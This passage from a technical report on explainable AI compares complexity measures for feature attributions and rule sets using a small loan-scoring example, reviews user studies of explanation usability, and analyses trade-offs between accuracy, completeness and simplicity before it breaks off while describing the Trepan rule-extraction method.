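The shortened attribution leaves 2 of the loan applicant's 10 points unexplained, but it gives the reader two numbers instead of four. An evaluator can find out whether that makes it easier to use by timing and testing people. A far quicker method is to calculate a number from the explanation itself and use it as a proxy for the reader's effort.

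### Counting features

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of features with a non-zero attribution, which is 4 for the Shapley attribution and 2 for the shortened one. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses this count as its basic measure. A feature that contributes a thousandth of a point counts as much as one that contributes 5 points, so *DocXEval* counts only features whose attribution isn't negligible, which means the evaluator has to decide what is negligible.

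*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) reports another count, the number of top-ranked features that make up 80% of the attributed total. The two largest Shapley values add up to 8 of the 10 points, so the count is two. The two largest values from one-at-a-time removal add up to only 9 of 12, or 75%, so the count is three. With a threshold of 90%, both counts are three.

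### Entropy and the Gini index

Two other measures avoid a threshold by looking at how evenly the attribution is spread. Bhatt and colleagues turn each feature's attribution into a share of the total, ignoring its sign, and take the entropy of the shares:

p(i) = |φ(i)| / Σ |φ(j)|

entropy = − Σ p(i) ln p(i)

A feature with a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. As *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes, the entropy lies between 0 and the natural logarithm of the number of features. It is 0 when one feature has the whole attribution and reaches the maximum when all shares are equal. The Shapley values have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which contribute 0.347, 0.361, 0.230 and 0.230, for a total of 1.168 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The maximum for four features is 1.386 nats.

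The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, works in the opposite direction, so a higher value means a simpler explanation. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, reports it under the name "sparseness". With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest as v(1) to v(n),

Gini = 2 Σ i · v(i) / [ n Σ v(i) ] − (n + 1) / n

For the Shapley values, the sorted list is 1, 1, 3, 5. The first sum is 1 + 2 + 9 + 20 = 32, so the index is 64/40 − 5/4 = 0.35. The index would be 0 if all four attributions were equal and 0.75 if one feature had all the attribution.

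| Attribution | Non-zero features | Features for 80% | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4 | 2 | 1.168 | 0.35 |
| Shortened | 2 | 2 | 0.662 | 0.56 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 4 | 3 | 1.199 | 0.33 |
| Halved Shapley | 4 | 2 | 1.168 | 0.35 |
| Misordered | 4 | 2 | 1.168 | 0.35 |

The misordered attribution gets the same result as the Shapley attribution in every column, because none of these measures depends on which feature has which number. Low complexity is therefore no evidence that an explanation is true. An explanation that always gave the whole score to the recent move would have an entropy of 0, the best possible.

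These measures can also change while the reader's task stays the same. Suppose the loan model had 96 more features that it never used, and the reader still saw only the two numbers in the shortened attribution. The Gini index would rise from 0.56 to 0.98. The entropy would stay at 0.662, but *BEExAI* rescales entropy to a range of 0 to 1, and the rescaled value would fall from 0.48 to 0.14. An evaluator who compares these figures across datasets is therefore partly comparing the number of unused features.

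The units of the attribution also affect the Gini index. Delbianco and Tohmé compare several attribution methods on a model of mobile-phone prices. Every method needs three features to reach 80% of the total, but the Gini index is 0.616 for their own method and 0.556 for SHAP. Their method divides the variance of the predictions among the features, while the SHAP figures are average absolute contributions. Variance grows with the square of an effect, so features with large effects get a larger share. Squaring the loan applicant's four Shapley values would raise their Gini index from 0.35 to 0.56, but the reader would still have four numbers to read.

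Averaging explanations can have the opposite effect. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features and two explanations, each of which names a different feature. Both have an entropy of 0, but their average gives the features equal weight and so has the highest entropy possible, ln 2. A team that averages several methods to reduce noise may therefore produce something more complex than any of them. (Bhatt and colleagues designed ways of combining explanations that avoid this.)

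Entropy also depends on how the designer divides the input. If the bank recorded low income as two separate fields with 2.5 points each, the entropy of the Shapley attribution would rise from 1.168 to 1.515. If it instead merged the missed payment and the short history into one entry called "credit record", the entropy would fall to 0.943. The merged list is shorter, but the reader has to know what "credit record" includes.

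### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a measure that does run the model. It is the number of top-ranked features that have to stay fixed for the output to remain about the same when all the others vary:

effective complexity = smallest k such that the average of loss( f(x), f(x with only the top k features fixed) ) < ε

Here the loss can be the squared difference between the two scores, and ε is the error that the evaluator is willing to tolerate.

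For the loan applicant, suppose each feature that isn't held fixed is yes or no with equal probability, and the tolerance ε is 4, the square of a two-point error. If low income and the missed payment are held fixed, the score is 10, 9, 8 or 7, equally often. The average squared error is (0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/4 = 3.5, which is within the tolerance. Fixing low income alone gives an average squared error of 12.5, which exceeds it, so the Shapley attribution has an effective complexity of 2. The shortened, halved and one-at-a-time versions have the same effective complexity because they rank the same two features first.

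The misordered attribution ranks the recent move and the short history first. With these two fixed, the score can still be 10, 7, 4 or 1, and the average squared error is 31.5. Fixing low income as well still leaves an error of 4.5, so the attribution's effective complexity is 4. Effective complexity shows that the attribution is false, but only because it partly measures correctness. Like sufficiency, it tests whether the named features are enough to maintain the score.

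Effective complexity also differs from the amount a reader sees. The Shapley attribution still has four entries, and the result only suggests that the designer could drop two of them if errors of about two points don't matter. With a tolerance of 1, the designer would need to keep at least three.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat the features as a separate source of complexity. They measure it as the mutual information between the original input and the features used in the explanation, with lower values meaning simpler features. In a test on ten measurements of medieval handwriting, sorting each measurement into a few ranges reduced the mutual information from 8.80 to 0.92. Overwriting three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value also reduced it, to 3.70. The overwriting can't have made the features easier to understand, and it caused LIME to misidentify which measurements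 supported the model's answer.

### Timing readers of rule sets

For rule sets, the usual measures are the number of rules and the number of conditions. The two rules that covered every refusal at a cut-off of 7 have five conditions in total:

- Refuse if the applicant has a low income and a missed payment.
- Refuse if the applicant has a low income, a short history and a recent move.

The designer could instead define an "unsettled" applicant as one with a short history and a recent move. One rule would then be enough: refuse if the applicant has a low income and is either unsettled or has missed a payment. Including the definition, there are still five conditions, so counting conditions can't show which version is easier to use.

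Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of difference in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Participants read rule sets about which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines suited them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or say whether a change to the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

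Each of three experiments varied one kind of complexity. The first varied the length, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each line's conclusion. The second introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, such as "unsettled", each standing for a combination of conditions. In the third, the relevant conditions appeared between 2 and 5 times. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each experiment in each of the two settings. They analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't appear distracted. The table shows the estimated extra time per question, in seconds, among those who answered correctly.

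| Change to the rule set | Medicine setting | Food setting |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.35 | 1.57 |
| One more new concept | 6.04 | 5.88 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.90 | 0.88 |

New concepts have a clear effect in both settings, but the effect of repetition is too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's text describes the effect of length as significant only in the food setting, but its table gives much smaller p-values for the medicine setting, so the text has probably swapped the two.

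None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead.

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, but part of this difference between concepts and lines may come from the design of the experiments. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the longer account, reports that every concept was necessary for reaching the answer. In the length experiment, however, a reader could skim the conditions for the line that applied. Six seconds is therefore the time added by a concept that the reader has to work through, and one that the reader can skim may add much less.

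Lage and colleagues also compared naming a concept and defining it once with writing out its conditions inside the rules. Participants were about 13 seconds faster in the medicine setting and 8 seconds faster in the food setting when the conditions were written out, although the researchers had expected naming the concept to save time. This suggests that the bank's two original rules would be quicker to use than the version with "unsettled" applicants. The result might not hold for a familiar concept or for one that occurs in many rules, and Lage and colleagues recommend testing both cases.

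### Predicting the model and noticing its mistakes

Time is only part of the burden on a reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, to test whether a simple, visible model helps people predict its output, follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group had no model. The other groups saw a model with either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all the models gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how the model was presented.

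Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its workings, even though the model was generally more accurate than they were. The test also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct these errors.

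The later experiments point to information overload as the cause. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. Participants who could see the workings also corrected mistakes better if they had made their own estimate before seeing the model's. In an analysis planned only after the first results, the group that saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices. Showing the weights took attention that readers needed for the apartment, and no measure calculated from the explanation alone would detect this.

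Error detection is easy to misread, because a reader who distrusts every output will catch every mistake. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, avoided this problem by scoring correct and incorrect model outputs separately. Their 139 participants, surveyed in 2022, saw a photograph, its true label and an explanation, and judged whether the model had classified it correctly. Half the outputs were right, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

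Participants shown SHAP heatmaps recognised 78% of the model's mistakes, more than with any other method. But they also rejected about two thirds of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was only 0.558. Those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps accepted 78% of the correct answers but caught only about 42% of the mistakes. Participants had the best overall accuracy, 0.698, when shown the model's confidence scores for its top three answers. These scores are simpler than a heatmap, but they also relate more directly to whether the model's answer is correct, so the experiment doesn't show how much their simplicity helped.

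### Readers' own reports of effort

Evaluators often ask readers how hard an explanation was to use. Lage and colleagues found in their experiments that these ratings largely followed response times. They caution that this may be because participants were paid a fixed fee, so quicker answers meant a higher hourly rate.

Readers can also rate an explanation highly even though it takes them longer to use. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, asked 57 psychology students to predict how an AI system would classify wines. Three groups had a decision tree of one, two or three levels that approximated the system, and a fourth group had no tree. Students with the three-level tree took roughly three times as long to decide as those with the one-level tree, with very similar accuracy. Yet the three-level group rated their understanding of the system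 and their trust in it highest. Students with shallow trees generally trusted the system less than those with no tree.

An evaluator would choose the one-level tree here based on time, but the three-level tree based on ratings. Neither choice is well supported, because each group had only about 14 students. The design also limits what the ratings can show, because the students judged their own understanding, the task was easy enough for accuracy to reach a ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues had told the students that the system was nearly perfect. A long explanation may look thorough without helping anyone predict the model better.

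Graphs need their own complexity measures, because a single curve can be simple or intricate. In a generalised additive model (GAM), each feature has a curve that shows how many points it adds at each value, and the prediction is the sum of these points. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) relates visual properties, such as the number of kinks (peaks and troughs), to the mental effort that readers report. A loan model in which points rise with debt up to 15 thousand and fall afterwards has one such kink. Counting features would not distinguish it from a model in which points only rise.

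Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) compare three kinds of graph in *COGAM*. In their summary, straight lines for a few features take the least effort to read but are the least accurate, full curves are accurate but take the most effort, and their own simplified curves fall in between on effort while staying accurate. *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article by their university department, NUS Computing, describes how they estimated the effort. They counted the visual chunks in a graph and calibrated the count against the time people took to read it. The user study then tested how easily people could read the explanations, whether they remembered them, and whether they could apply them to new cases.

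### When a shorter explanation is harder to use

People who argue for short explanations usually cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an item is whatever the reader treats as a unit. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to some readers and three to anyone who recognises the American agencies. Similarly, a loan officer who describes applicants as "unsettled" every day can read the word as one item, while an applicant has to look up the definition and remember two conditions.

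An effect of expertise is therefore plausible, but these studies provide little evidence for it. More than half of Lage and colleagues' recruits failed to qualify for the analysis, which they attribute to having designed the tasks for expert users. Labarta and colleagues found no sign that education or experience with machine learning affected accuracy, although many of their participants had a university background. Studies with the intended readers are more informative. For example, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) measured mental effort, performance and time among 271 prospective physicians.

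Interactions can make a longer explanation easier to use. Suppose the loan applicant wants to know what the score would be without the low income. The Shapley attribution gives low income 5 points, which suggests a score of 5, but the correct answer is 4. An explanation that lists 4 points for low income, 3 for the missed payment, 1 for the recent move and 2 for the combination of low income and a short history gives the right answer, because removing low income removes both the 4 and the 2. Its entropy is 1.280, compared with 1.168 for the Shapley attribution, so the Shapley attribution rates as simpler even though it leads this reader to the wrong answer. Entropy also counts the interaction as an ordinary entry, although a number that depends on two conditions is harder to interpret.

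The burden on the reader also depends on the task. In Lage and colleagues' length experiments, with rule sets of the same complexity, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would affect a recommendation than to work out a recommendation. An explanation that is easy to use for one purpose may even have drawbacks for another. Lage and colleagues cite Bussone and colleagues' study of clinical decision support systems, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short or missing explanations had the opposite effects.

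Long explanations often overwhelm people. Zhang and colleagues summarise a research programme by the American defence agency DARPA that included 11 user studies with about 12,700 participants. Most users liked the explanations and found them useful, but information overload was a frequent problem. Designers therefore have good reason to start with a short explanation, as long as someone then checks that it is sufficient for the task.

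### What the cheap measures are good for

An evaluator can calculate entropy or count rules for thousands of explanations in seconds, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. Developers can also build a size limit into the training of a surrogate or rule set, which they can't do with a questionnaire. User experiments take longer. Lage and colleagues paid each participant only $3, but their experiments ran from July to December 2018 and covered three kinds of complexity in one form of explanation.

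Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez sensibly recommend using calculated measures to choose a small set of explanations for a user study, not to replace the study. Lage and colleagues found that the kinds of complexity had the same order of importance in the easiest task as in the hardest, so a simple study in which people only work out the model's output may be enough to compare rule sets.

Complexity measures are most trustworthy when the explanations being compared differ in little else. If two rule sets use the same conditions and the same readers apply them to the same task, the one with fewer lines will probably be quicker to use. Counting lines and pixels doesn't support a similar conclusion about a rule set and a heatmap, because the two counts have no common unit.

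Lage, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Zhang and their colleagues varied the number of lines, concepts, features and tree levels, so their results apply to size counts. They did not test whether people find an attribution easier to use when it has lower entropy or a higher Gini index. The loan applicant's attributions by Shapley values and by one-at-a-time removal have entropies of 1.168 and 1.199. Both give the reader four numbers for the same four features, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a reader would notice the difference in entropy.

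## Trade-offs among the three criteria

Suppose again that the bank refuses the five of the sixteen possible applicants who score 7 or more on the loan model. Each rule set below explains these refusals. Applicants who match none of a set's rules count as approved.

| Refuse if the applicant has | Conditions | Agreement with the model | Refusals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| a low income | 1 | 13 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
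| a low income and a missed payment | 2 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 5 |
| a low income and a missed payment, or a low income, a short history and a recent move | 5 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |

Here, agreement measures correlation, coverage of refusals measures completeness, and the number of conditions measures complexity. No rule set is best on all three criteria. The income rule is the shortest and covers every refusal, but it also refuses three applicants whom the bank approves. The two-condition rule's only mistake is to miss one applicant whom the bank refuses. The five-condition set makes no mistakes but is the longest.

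A trade-off curve shows the best achievable value of one criterion at each level of another. For rule sets of this kind, the best agreement is 11 applicants with no conditions ("approve everyone"), 13 with one and 15 with two. It stays at 15 with three or four conditions and reaches 16 with five. The first two conditions therefore raise agreement by four applicants, and the next three raise it by only one.

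A rule set is dominated if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. There is no reason to choose a dominated rule set, whichever criterion matters most. For example, the income rule dominates "Refuse if the applicant has a low income and a short history". That rule has two conditions, agrees with the model on 13 applicants and covers three refusals. The income rule is shorter, agrees with the model on just as many applicants and covers all five refusals.

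Whether an option is dominated depends on which criteria count. For example, a set might have one rule for applicants with a low income and a missed payment and another for applicants with a low income and a short history. This set has four conditions and agrees with the model on 15 applicants. The two-condition rule agrees with the model on just as many, so it dominates the set if only agreement and length count. It no longer does if coverage also counts, because the set covers all five refusals and the rule covers only four.

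An evaluator could avoid these comparisons by combining the criteria into one total, such as the number of applicants on whom the rules agree with the model minus w points per condition. The weight w is the number of extra disagreements with the model that the evaluator would accept to save the reader one condition. Among the three sets in the table, the five-condition set scores highest if w is below 1/3, the two-condition rule if w is between 1/3 and 2, and the income rule if w is above 2. Anyone who sees only the totals can't tell that the ranking depends on w.

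Ranking by the total can also rule out a reasonable option. The four-condition set beats the income rule only if w is below 2/3, and it beats the five-condition set only if w is above 1, so it never has the best total. Adding points for covered refusals doesn't help, because all three sets cover all five refusals. Yet the four-condition set would be a good choice for a loan officer who must account for every refusal on a form with room for four conditions. The evaluator should therefore report the criteria separately.

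### Comparing methods along the whole curve

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) recommends judging an explanation method along the whole curve from the most interpretable description to the most complete one. In the paper, a more complete description is an accurate one that lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, so the term covers both correlation and completeness as this report uses them. A list of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete but hard to interpret. ResNet, the paper's example of an image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and needs about 10 billion operations to classify one image.

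Comparing methods at a single point on the curve can hide a difference between them, as the loan model shows. Suppose one method can produce only a single rule, while another can produce several. With a limit of two conditions, both find "low income and missed payment" and agree with the model on 15 applicants. With a limit of five, the second method agrees on 16, but the first stays at 15 because no single rule describes all the refusals.

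The comparison needs a measure of complexity that suits both methods. Gilpin and colleagues find simplified models such as LIME's attractive because an evaluator can plot their faithfulness against their complexity, measured by the number of non-zero weights.

Gilpin and colleagues also have an ethical reason for wanting the whole curve. They consider it fundamentally unethical to increase people's trust with a simplified description if those people cannot understand its limitations. They prefer systems that can also give more detailed descriptions, even if these are harder to read.

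More detail need not overwhelm readers if they get it in stages. In the user study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, participants who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in significantly more content than those who got summaries, and reported about the same mental load. Participants who saw all the details at once were not consistently better at criticising the system than those who saw a summary. How burdensome the same information is can therefore depend on how the designer presents it, which a count of conditions doesn't measure.

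### Soundness and completeness in a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how correlation (which they call soundness) and completeness affect real readers.

Their system first found artists based on listeners with similar tastes, then used a collection of 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight recommended songs. They had explanations on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the system had chosen it. Everyone's explanations included a list of the song features the system could use, but the other information varied by group.

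| Soundness, completeness | Basis of the song explanation | Similar listeners shown | Also included |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Examples from the 100 trees | 15 | Certainty and a flow chart of the whole process |
| Medium, medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Certainty |
| High, low | Examples from the 100 trees | 5 | Nothing |
| Low, high | One tree with a single feature | 15 | Certainty and the flow chart |

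Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements about the system from correct ones and rescaling the result to 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to be the best compromise and the fullest ones to overload people.

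Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average score, while the group with high soundness and low completeness scored among the worst. Participants with sound explanations also expressed uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others (7.0 versus 3.3 times per person).

Participants' opinions of the explanations were more divided. Those who saw explanations with low soundness and high completeness thought the benefits outweighed the effort by the widest margin, but they gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and nothing else. They correctly suspected that the explanations were unsound, but wrongly believed that important information was missing.

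With four or five people per group, these results are suggestive at best. The experiment didn't vary complexity separately. Examples from 100 trees are sounder than a tree with one feature but much harder to read, so complexity may have caused the confusion among participants with sound explanations. No group received explanations low in both soundness and completeness, which is how Kulesza and colleagues characterise many commercial explanations. The more complete explanations differed in several ways at once, although the flow chart probably mattered more than the certainty figures, which only two participants mentioned.

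A participant who studied an unsound explanation carefully could lose points for repeating it. Kulesza and colleagues counted it as a mistake to say that the system followed a single path through one decision tree, but the medium group saw only a single tree.

Kulesza and colleagues advise designers whose users won't read a full explanation to reduce soundness and keep completeness. This may be acceptable for a playlist, where a wrong explanation does the listener little harm. But a loan applicant given a simple but false reason for a refusal may spend months correcting the wrong thing, so a bank would do better to give fewer reasons and say that the list is incomplete.

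### Combining explanations and searching for simple ones

Some methods try to control the trade-off while constructing an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues start with several attributions of the same output and look for a combination whose entropy is no higher than that of any of them, which a plain average doesn't guarantee. One of their procedures moves from each attribution towards the average in small steps, changing one feature at a time and keeping a step only if it lowers the entropy. It also moves from the average towards each attribution, then returns the result with the lowest entropy.

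For the loan applicant, we can combine the Shapley attribution (5, 3, 1, 1) with one-at-a-time removal (6, 3, 2, 1). Their average is (5.5, 3, 1.5, 1). The procedure starts from the Shapley attribution and moves towards this average. It raises low income to 5.5, because this makes the attribution more concentrated, but leaves the short history at 1. The result, (5.5, 3, 1, 1), has an entropy of 1.145, compared with 1.168 for the Shapley attribution and 1.199 for removal. Its mean squared error when we remove pairs of features is also lower, at 0.46 instead of 0.67, but its attributions add up to 10.5 instead of 10.

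The procedure never runs the model, so the lower error is luck. Suppose one of the attributions falsely gives all 10 points to the recent move. Its entropy is 0, so the combination must also have an entropy of 0. Every step from this attribution towards the average raises the entropy or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure keeps the false attribution. The guarantee covers only entropy, so an evaluator should remove inaccurate attributions before combining the rest.

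The other procedure looks for the lowest entropy on the line between each pair of attributions. If no attribution is negative, the lowest point is always at one end of the line, so the procedure returns the simplest of the original attributions. It can improve on them only when positive and negative values cancel out.

A search for rule sets can include the model directly by using a joint objective that rewards agreement and coverage and penalises length. This at least prevents the search from allowing unlimited error for the sake of simplicity. But a joint objective is a weighted total, so it has the same problem as the total for the loan rules, and no choice of w would make the search return the four-condition set. A search that maximises agreement while using at most four conditions and covering every refusal would find a set of this kind. The limit is also easier to justify to a reader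 than a weight, because it can be based on the space on a form or a test of how many conditions people can use.

### Whether more faithful explanations are more complex

A strict trade-off between accuracy and simplicity would mean that the attribution methods that track a model best also give the most complex explanations. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* provides figures to check this. It compares LIME, Kernel SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and feature ablation (one-at-a-time removal) on 32 datasets and three types of model. It sorts the results into 20 groups by the models' predictive performance and by whether all the models classified the example correctly or all got it wrong. The averages below come from one of the largest performance ranges, for examples that all the models classified correctly.

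| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Entropy (lower is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 | 2.040 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 | 3.613 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 | 3.405 |

The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with the changes in the prediction when the evaluator perturbs features. Feature ablation has the best average on this measure and the lowest average entropy in all 20 groups, so there is no sign of a trade-off between faithfulness and low entropy. However, according to the paper, feature ablation and the faithfulness estimate rely on similar perturbations, which favours feature ablation.

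Selectivity is a fairer comparison. It removes features in order of importance, as a deletion curve does, and the three methods score almost the same on it. By this measure, feature ablation is about as faithful as the others, and its explanations are much simpler as measured by entropy. However, small changes to the input occasionally alter its explanations drastically, a weakness that neither criterion measures.

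Whether there appears to be a trade-off between Kernel SHAP and LIME depends on the measure. Kernel SHAP is more complex, with higher entropy in all 20 groups. It also has the better faithfulness estimate in 19 of them, but LIME has the better selectivity in 14.

The extra entropy may be partly noise. LIME and Kernel SHAP each estimated their attributions from only 200 altered copies of an input, and the datasets had 93 features on average. Estimates from so few samples tend to give small non-zero values to features that hardly matter, which raises the entropy without describing the model any better. Feature ablation, by contrast, gives a feature exactly zero if removing it changes nothing. If noise is part of the cause, more samples would make the explanations simpler and more accurate.

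### The limit for explanations simpler than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given function. Let K(f) be the complexity of the model and K(g) that of an explanation g, which must give an output for every input. Then

if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x)

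where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also be a program for f. The shortest program for f could then be no longer than the one for g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem is sound, but it restricts explanations less than it may seem to. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the function a model computes, regardless of how the model is stored. If a network with millions of weights has learned exactly the loan formula, the one-line formula is a perfect explanation of it. Nobody can generally calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of a model, so a bank can't use the theorem to work out how much simpler than its network an exact explanation could be. A short program may also be hard for a person to follow.

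The theorem also assumes that the explanation gives an output for every input. The rule "if the applicant has a low income and a missed payment, the bank refuses" is simpler than the model and never wrong, because it makes no claim about other applicants. The designer of an explanation much simpler than the model must therefore accept errors, which lower correlation, or omissions, which lower completeness, but can choose between them.

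The theorem also does not limit how small the loss can be. When the two-condition rule counts everyone else as approved, it is wrong about one type of applicant, but the error has no practical effect if nobody of that type ever applies. A simpler explanation can have an average error of zero if it differs from the model only on inputs that never occur, so Rao's claim that every simpler explanation has an average error above zero does not always hold.

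Rao also estimates how complex an explanation has to be when there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The construction divides the possible inputs into small cubes and gives one output for each. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of divisions for every feature, which multiplies the number of cubes by 16 for four features and by about a million for twenty. But this is an upper limit. A weighted sum of twenty features also meets the condition on steepness, and it fits on one line. Rao's lower limit grows only in proportion to the number of features, so it doesn't confirm Rao's claim that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

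Local explanations can be simpler because they cover fewer cases. Among applicants with a low income, the loan formula becomes 4 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4, which is exact and has no interaction terms. However, it applies to only half of the possible applicants.

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. A bank can avoid the conflict by giving up unrestricted capabilities and using a model short enough to read. The theorem doesn't address whether this would make the bank's lending decisions worse.

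### Rankings of collinear features

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads). The three properties that it claims no ranking of collinear features can combine have precise definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
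- It is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with coverage or with attributions adding up to the score.

The proof needs two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. For example, if missed payments and recent moves always coincide, one training run might produce a model that gives 3 points to missed payments and 1 to recent moves, and another run might produce the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say missed payments. A stable ranking must then put missed payments first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second model.

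The core proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It is less certain how often the problem arises. They argue that standard training procedures inevitably produce such pairs of models, but this depends on a step they call informal. They also report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, which suggests that the problem is common even if it is not inevitable.

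The preprint's claim that ranking two collinear features is a coin flip holds only if the features are interchangeable. Its lending example uses income and the ratio of debt to income, with a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. These are different quantities, and if one predicts repayment better, training may favour it most of the time. The preprint's quantitative predictions are also rough. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, its basic formula implies that the model uses the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as the others in its group, but in the experiments the ratio was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

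Whether an explanation should be stable in this sense is also debatable. An applicant refused by a bank needs to know what the model behind the refusal did, even if the bank has since retrained it and the new model ranks the features differently. The instability is a good reason to question the bank's choice of model, but it isn't a fault in the explanation of either model.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many separately trained models and reporting ties. If training favours neither feature, the average for the loan data gives 2 points each to missed payments and recent moves. This is a sensible summary of what models trained on this data generally rely on, but it is wrong for a deployed model that gives missed payments 3 points and recent moves 1. Caraker and colleagues recognise that describing models in general and explaining one particular model are separate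 goals, and they prove that these goals conflict. They don't show that correlation, completeness and complexity conflict when the bank explains one particular model.

### Telling forced trade-offs from poor methods

The loan decision depends on all four features. For each one, there is some applicant whose result would change if only that feature changed. Any explanation that correctly predicts every decision must therefore mention all four, so the model forces the trade-off whichever explanation method is used.

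The exact rule set has a fifth condition only because the format requires separate rules, which makes "low income" appear twice. A single sentence avoids the repetition: refuse if the applicant has a low income and either a missed payment or both a short history and a recent move. This version has four conditions and matches the model on all sixteen applicants. It would have to be tested to see whether people can use it more quickly than two separate rules, because the nested "either" and "both" may slow them down more than the repeated condition does.

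Because low income and a short history interact, there is also no attribution with one number per feature that can predict the effect of every removal by adding up its numbers. A list with a separate entry for the interaction can, and it still needs only four entries because a short history adds nothing by itself.

The halved Shapley attribution is exactly as complex as the original but predicts the effects of removals much less accurately, so its extra error comes entirely from the method rather than from lower complexity.

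An evaluator who is told that a more accurate explanation would be too complicated can therefore look for one, in any format, that is more accurate and no worse on the other criteria. If the evaluator finds one, the claim is false. A failed search gives the claim some support but doesn't prove it, because a better explanation may exist that nobody has tried. For the loan model we can prove that four features are necessary, but for a large neural network the evaluator can usually only compare the available methods.

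## Rule extraction judged by the three criteria

An evaluator can measure a set of rules on all three criteria by counting cases and conditions, without removing features or choosing a baseline. This may be partly why Cui and colleagues judged rule extraction the most advanced and promising kind of explanation in 2019. To test their judgment, we need to know whether rule extractors can do well on all three criteria at once and whether they outperform other explanation methods.

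### Growing a tree from the model's answers

Trepan, Craven and Shavlik's method, can query the network for its classification of any input. It grows a decision tree in five steps.

1. It labels the training examples with the network's answers and starts with a single leaf, which gives the most common answer.
2. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that the leaf gets wrong.
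3. It gathers at least 1,000 examples that arrive at this leaf. If the training data has too few, it generates more by drawing a random value for each feature, within the conditions on the path to the leaf, and asks the network to classify them.
4. It splits the leaf with the question that best separates the network's answers. This can be an m-of-n question, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
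5. It stops splitting a leaf when it is confident that at least 95% of the cases there get the same answer, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

(The numbers are Craven and Shavlik's settings.)

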